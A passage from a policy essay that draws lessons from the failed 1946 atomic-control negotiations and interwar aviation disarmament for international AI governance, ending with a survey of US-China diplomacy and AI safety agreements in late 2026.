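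Aviation is therefore the better model for regulating commercial AI products, while the ADA is more useful for controlling the largest training runs. An authority could use both, with ICAO-style certification for most products and continuous inspection of large data centres. It would still have to prevent governments from turning commercial data centres to military use, a problem the Geneva conference never solved even for airliners.

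## What do the failed negotiations suggest for AI agreements?

Even a well-designed AI authority would need rival governments to accept it. Zaidi and Dafoe studied the atomic negotiations for lessons about later technologies, including AI. The American research institute RAND published a similar study by Boudreaux, Smitt and colleagues (2025), *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance*. Their lessons are about how governments and advisers behave, so they could apply to AI even though chips differ from uranium.

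### How long does a crisis help?

Zaidi and Dafoe find that governments will seriously consider plans that normally look naive, provided that the technology is spectacularly disruptive and people feel that ordinary international politics has failed. Both were true in 1945. Governments were already founding the United Nations and new bodies to manage the world economy, and many of the scientists who had built the bomb were campaigning for international control.

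This period was short. By the time Baruch gave his speech, ten months after Hiroshima, Truman was losing interest because he had decided that concessions would not change Soviet foreign policy. The talks lasted another three years, but Zaidi and Dafoe think the American government was already negotiating only for propaganda. During the Second World War, governments were also willing to discuss a world airline at Chicago, but they rejected it in the second week. Crises have led governments to consider radical plans, but the great powers still turned them down.

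A crisis can also make violent plans respectable. In the late 1940s Bertrand Russell, who had long wanted a world government, called on the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with war before the Soviets had the atomic bomb.

Campaigners who want an AI agreement should have a text ready before a crisis. The five consultants started work more than five months after Hiroshima, partly because wartime secrecy had kept almost everyone from thinking about the problem earlier. AI campaigners are better prepared, since groups such as MIRI have already published draft treaties.

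### Supporters who may not want a deal

Some powerful supporters of international control were what Zaidi and Dafoe call "realists", people who judge a policy by its effect on national power. They hoped that negotiating would make them popular at home, and that the Soviet Union would take the blame if the talks failed. Byrnes also had a bureaucratic motive, since setting up Acheson's committee kept atomic policy in the State Department and away from Congress.

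These people got a plan to the United Nations but made little effort to save it. When Gromyko presented the Soviet proposals, Baruch's team thought it too early to reject them openly and instead told reporters anonymously that the United States could not accept them. Sincere supporters also gave up. In 1947 Oppenheimer, who had done the most to design the ADA, asked Baruch's replacement to withdraw from the talks.

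Motives alone are a poor guide to whether a deal is possible. The United States and the Soviet Union backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty out of self-interest, and it worked far better than the plans of 1946. Negotiators need to know whether a supporter would gain from a signed agreement or only from being seen to negotiate.

Zaidi and Dafoe also suggest looking for officials who are about to leave office, because they can propose idealistic policies at little personal risk. Their example is Stimson, who made his boldest proposal just before he retired. But because he was retiring, others had to defend it.

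### Secrecy and expert advice

Secrecy made American officials worse at judging their own position, since few people had enough information to challenge General Groves. It also did not keep the secrets very well. In August 1945 Groves approved publishing Smyth's official account of the bomb project, partly to justify the money he had spent. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. The first edition mentioned an unexpected "poisoning" of the Hanford reactors, in which a by-product had stalled the chain reaction. Groves cut this from the second edition, but Soviet readers compared the two editions and noticed the change.

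The researcher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, draws a lesson for AI from Soviet spying at Los Alamos. He argues that developers should not leave safety research until just before they build very powerful systems. Rivals would probably learn the key ideas and stay close behind, so the leader would have little time for the research.

Secrecy can also help negotiators. Zaidi and Dafoe mention President Nixon's approach to China and the Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestinians, where secret contacts let leaders make offers that their publics might have punished them for. The atomic case is therefore a warning against hiding technical facts from policymakers, but it gives much less reason to avoid private diplomacy. With AI, the people who know most about the newest models usually work for the companies that build them. A government that relied on one company's account could be misled,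 much as Groves misled Truman.

Independent scientists could correct such mistakes. Atomic scientists had been far more accurate than Groves about when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. They also organised quickly, founding the Federation of American Scientists in November 1945, according to the federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026).

But the scientists had trouble persuading politicians. The diplomat George Kennan called them as politically innocent as "six-year-old maidens", and Truman dismissed Oppenheimer as a "cry-baby scientist" after their first private meeting. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that technical experts need to learn politics and find allies. Doing so would probably have helped the scientists in March 1946, when Baruch's appointment surprised them. It is less likely to have produced a treaty, because Acheson understood Washington very well and still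 could not get Baruch to drop the veto clause.

Experts can also damage their case by promising too much, as the dispute over denaturing showed. AI researchers could lose trust in the same way if they promise reliable monitoring of chips before anyone has tested it between rivals.

### Offers that keep the leader ahead

Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They argue that rivals will not consider an AI proposal fair if it locks in one country's lead.

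The Geneva talks support this, because Germany walked out after the British draft denied it military aeroplanes. The atomic case supports it only in part, because the Soviet government kept rejecting international ownership even after the dispute over who should disarm first had narrowed.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the hardest case for this rule, because most countries accepted it although it openly preserves the lead of five countries. Boudreaux and colleagues explain that it became possible only once the two superpowers could each devastate the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. Many of the other countries did not much want a bomb, which suggests that countries may accept an unequal agreement if they do not plan to compete. A rival that expects to catch up, as China does today, is much less likely to accept one.

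Boudreaux and colleagues therefore think a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what "AI stability" would mean. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) have suggested one possible basis, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Like Plan A, it relies on the threat of attacks on AI infrastructure to stop either power from pursuing superintelligence alone. This might make both sides vulnerable to each other, as the superpowers were before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the superpowers had tested their nuclear weapons by then, while nobody knows how well sabotage would stop a determined AI project.

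### Can anyone generalise from these cases?

Hatz found her 43 works by searching two academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for English-language research. Each work had to focus on AI, explicitly draw on nuclear history, study a nuclear case or theory, and make recommendations. The works cover four subjects: the early development of a powerful technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. She finds the writers on domestic rules quite optimistic. Those who discuss an "IAEA for AI" are more doubtful, and most stress the model's limits as well as its uses.

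Her main finding is that researchers use the comparison in three ways that do not require AI to be much like atomic energy:

- **As a vocabulary.** Ideas such as deterrence help writers describe a rivalry precisely, including how it differs from the Cold War.
- **As a warning.** A policy that failed, or that worked only because of some feature of uranium, tells designers what to avoid.
- **As a stimulus.** Governments once took the ADA seriously, which makes it easier to discuss equally ambitious plans for AI.

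Hatz gives a convincing account of how researchers use nuclear history. It is weaker evidence that comparing AI with nuclear technology leads to good policy, because Hatz selected works by people who already thought the comparison was worth making, and nobody has yet tried most of their recommendations.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, worries about the comparison's effect on governments. A commission advising the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI in 2024, and the energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" the next year. In Caixin's *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* ("No, the AI race is not today's Manhattan Project", 2026), the historian Adam Tooze also criticises the comparison, which he thinks creates a sense of urgency and drama but sanitises the danger. These examples weaken Hatz's third point, since nuclear history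 can inspire a government to race as easily as to cooperate.

Gibbons does find the comparison helpful in one respect, because nuclear weapons and AI both place enormous responsibility on one person. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the head of an AI company can make a similarly personal decision to release a powerful model. But the harm from a model would come later, when other people misused it, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release. An AI agreement would therefore have to cover companies' decisions to release models, which the negotiators of 1946 had no reason to consider.

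Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the atomic negotiations are a single case and that one large shock could have changed the result. They recommend learning more from how people made decisions along the way than from the outcome. This is sensible, but people who study only failures still cannot tell which features caused them. Secrecy and self-interest, for example, were also present in negotiations that succeeded.

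Comparing several technologies helps a little. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) matches different kinds of AI to different precedents. Nuclear-style international control may suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor. The rules for genetic engineering may be a better precedent for AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, and the internet may be a better one for low-risk AI. The same AI system could move from one group to another as it became cheaper to run.

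The history of the nuclear rules also suggests aiming lower than the ADA's designers did. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* points out that governments adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. It adds that most nuclear crises have involved disputes over where peaceful use ends. Diplomats will probably have to negotiate the line between safe and dangerous AI too, because scientists are unlikely to find an obvious one.

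### How the politics differ

**Companies hold much of the technology.** Unlike Truman, an American president who wanted to trade away AI capability would first need power over private companies. Zaidi and Dafoe expect those companies to keep advancing the science whatever governments do. Tooze considers AI's origin in private companies the truly unprecedented feature of the threat it poses. Private control mostly makes agreement harder, because more people can refuse and many have money at stake. It helps in one way, since companies can make commitments before their governments do.

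**No event has settled opinion about the dangers of AI as Hiroshima did for the bomb.** After August 1945 nobody had to explain that the bomb could destroy a city. The risks of AI are more varied, and some depend on theories that many people find far-fetched. This makes agreement harder, though perhaps less than it seems. About sixty states came to Geneva in 1932 because they feared a knock-out blow that had never happened, and the destruction of Hiroshima did not lead to a treaty. An AI disaster would probably get leaders' attention, but it would not settle what each side has to give up.

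**The United States and China are closer in capability.** In 1946 the United States had atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none. The best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, are now some months behind the leading American systems. This should make an agreement easier, because the two countries could accept similar limits at the same time, and American officials have less reason to count on a twenty-year lead. But in one of the models that Hatz reviews, races between closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. A pause of a few months could also erase the leader's whole advantage, so a small lead may be as hard to give up as a large one.

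Zaidi and Dafoe note several other differences, which point in both directions:

| | The 1940s | AI today | Effect on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of getting further ahead | Falls once a country has an arsenal that can survive an attack | No obvious limit | Hinders, because there is no natural place to stop |
| Knowledge of the rival | Little shared culture or information | More of both | Helps |
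| Recent experience | A catastrophic world war | Nothing comparable | Hinders |
| Conflict of interests | Incompatible economic systems | Less of a contest in which one side must lose | Helps |
| Openness of research | Governments guarded the key methods | More public and international | Helps discussion but makes the technology harder to contain |

The judgement about conflicting interests dates from 2021 and now looks optimistic. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that competition between the United States and China will intensify as AI approaches human abilities. The point about value is also debatable. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that even an old, crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the strategic value of AI rises continuously. If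 so, a small violation of an AI agreement would matter less than one hidden bomb, and imperfect inspection would be easier to accept, unless a small lead could quickly grow into a large one.

### The diplomacy of late 2026

In September 2026, slowing AI development became a mainstream subject. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments, which experts assessed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* (Hendrix, 2026) is a panel discussion held two weeks before a planned meeting between the American and Chinese presidents. The main American worry was that slowing down would mean losing to China, which is reflected in the title of a Brookings podcast, *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026).

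This resembles the early months of 1946, when a radical idea suddenly seemed respectable. Some observers also had the same doubts about motives. Krasodomski (2026) wanted people to take Anthropic's warning seriously, but not to use it as cover for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing (*Is AI really getting out of control?*). Even if American companies were sincere, a slowdown that began while they were ahead could look to China much as the Baruch Plan looked to Moscow.

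On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. Incident alerts could still be useful, since sharing them doesn't require anyone to give up a lead. But the Paris Call cannot restrain the main rivals, and smaller countries may hesitate to go further alone, as Greece did at Geneva.

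The American position leaves some room for rules but little for a strong international authority. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) quotes the president as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they do not leave the country far behind China. Later in November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). An agreement that bound both countries would meet his condition about China more easily than rules for American companies alone.

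In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, possibly based in Shanghai. Washington might fear that such a body would in reality be Chinese, much as Skobeltsyn, the Soviet delegation's scientific adviser, predicted in 1946 that any organisation controlling atomic energy would in reality probably be American. The two governments also disagree about distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs. American agencies have accused Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended it in talks in July as a standard technique. The dispute could do some of the same damage as the atomic spy scandal by making any offer to share technology look foolish at home.

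On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The UNAEC approved a treaty outline within a year of its creation, but the Soviet Union had not agreed to its main terms, and the outline never became a treaty. A year may be enough to write an AI framework that most countries support. If the United States and China have not agreed on the main terms by then, a vote would only show how many countries were on each side.
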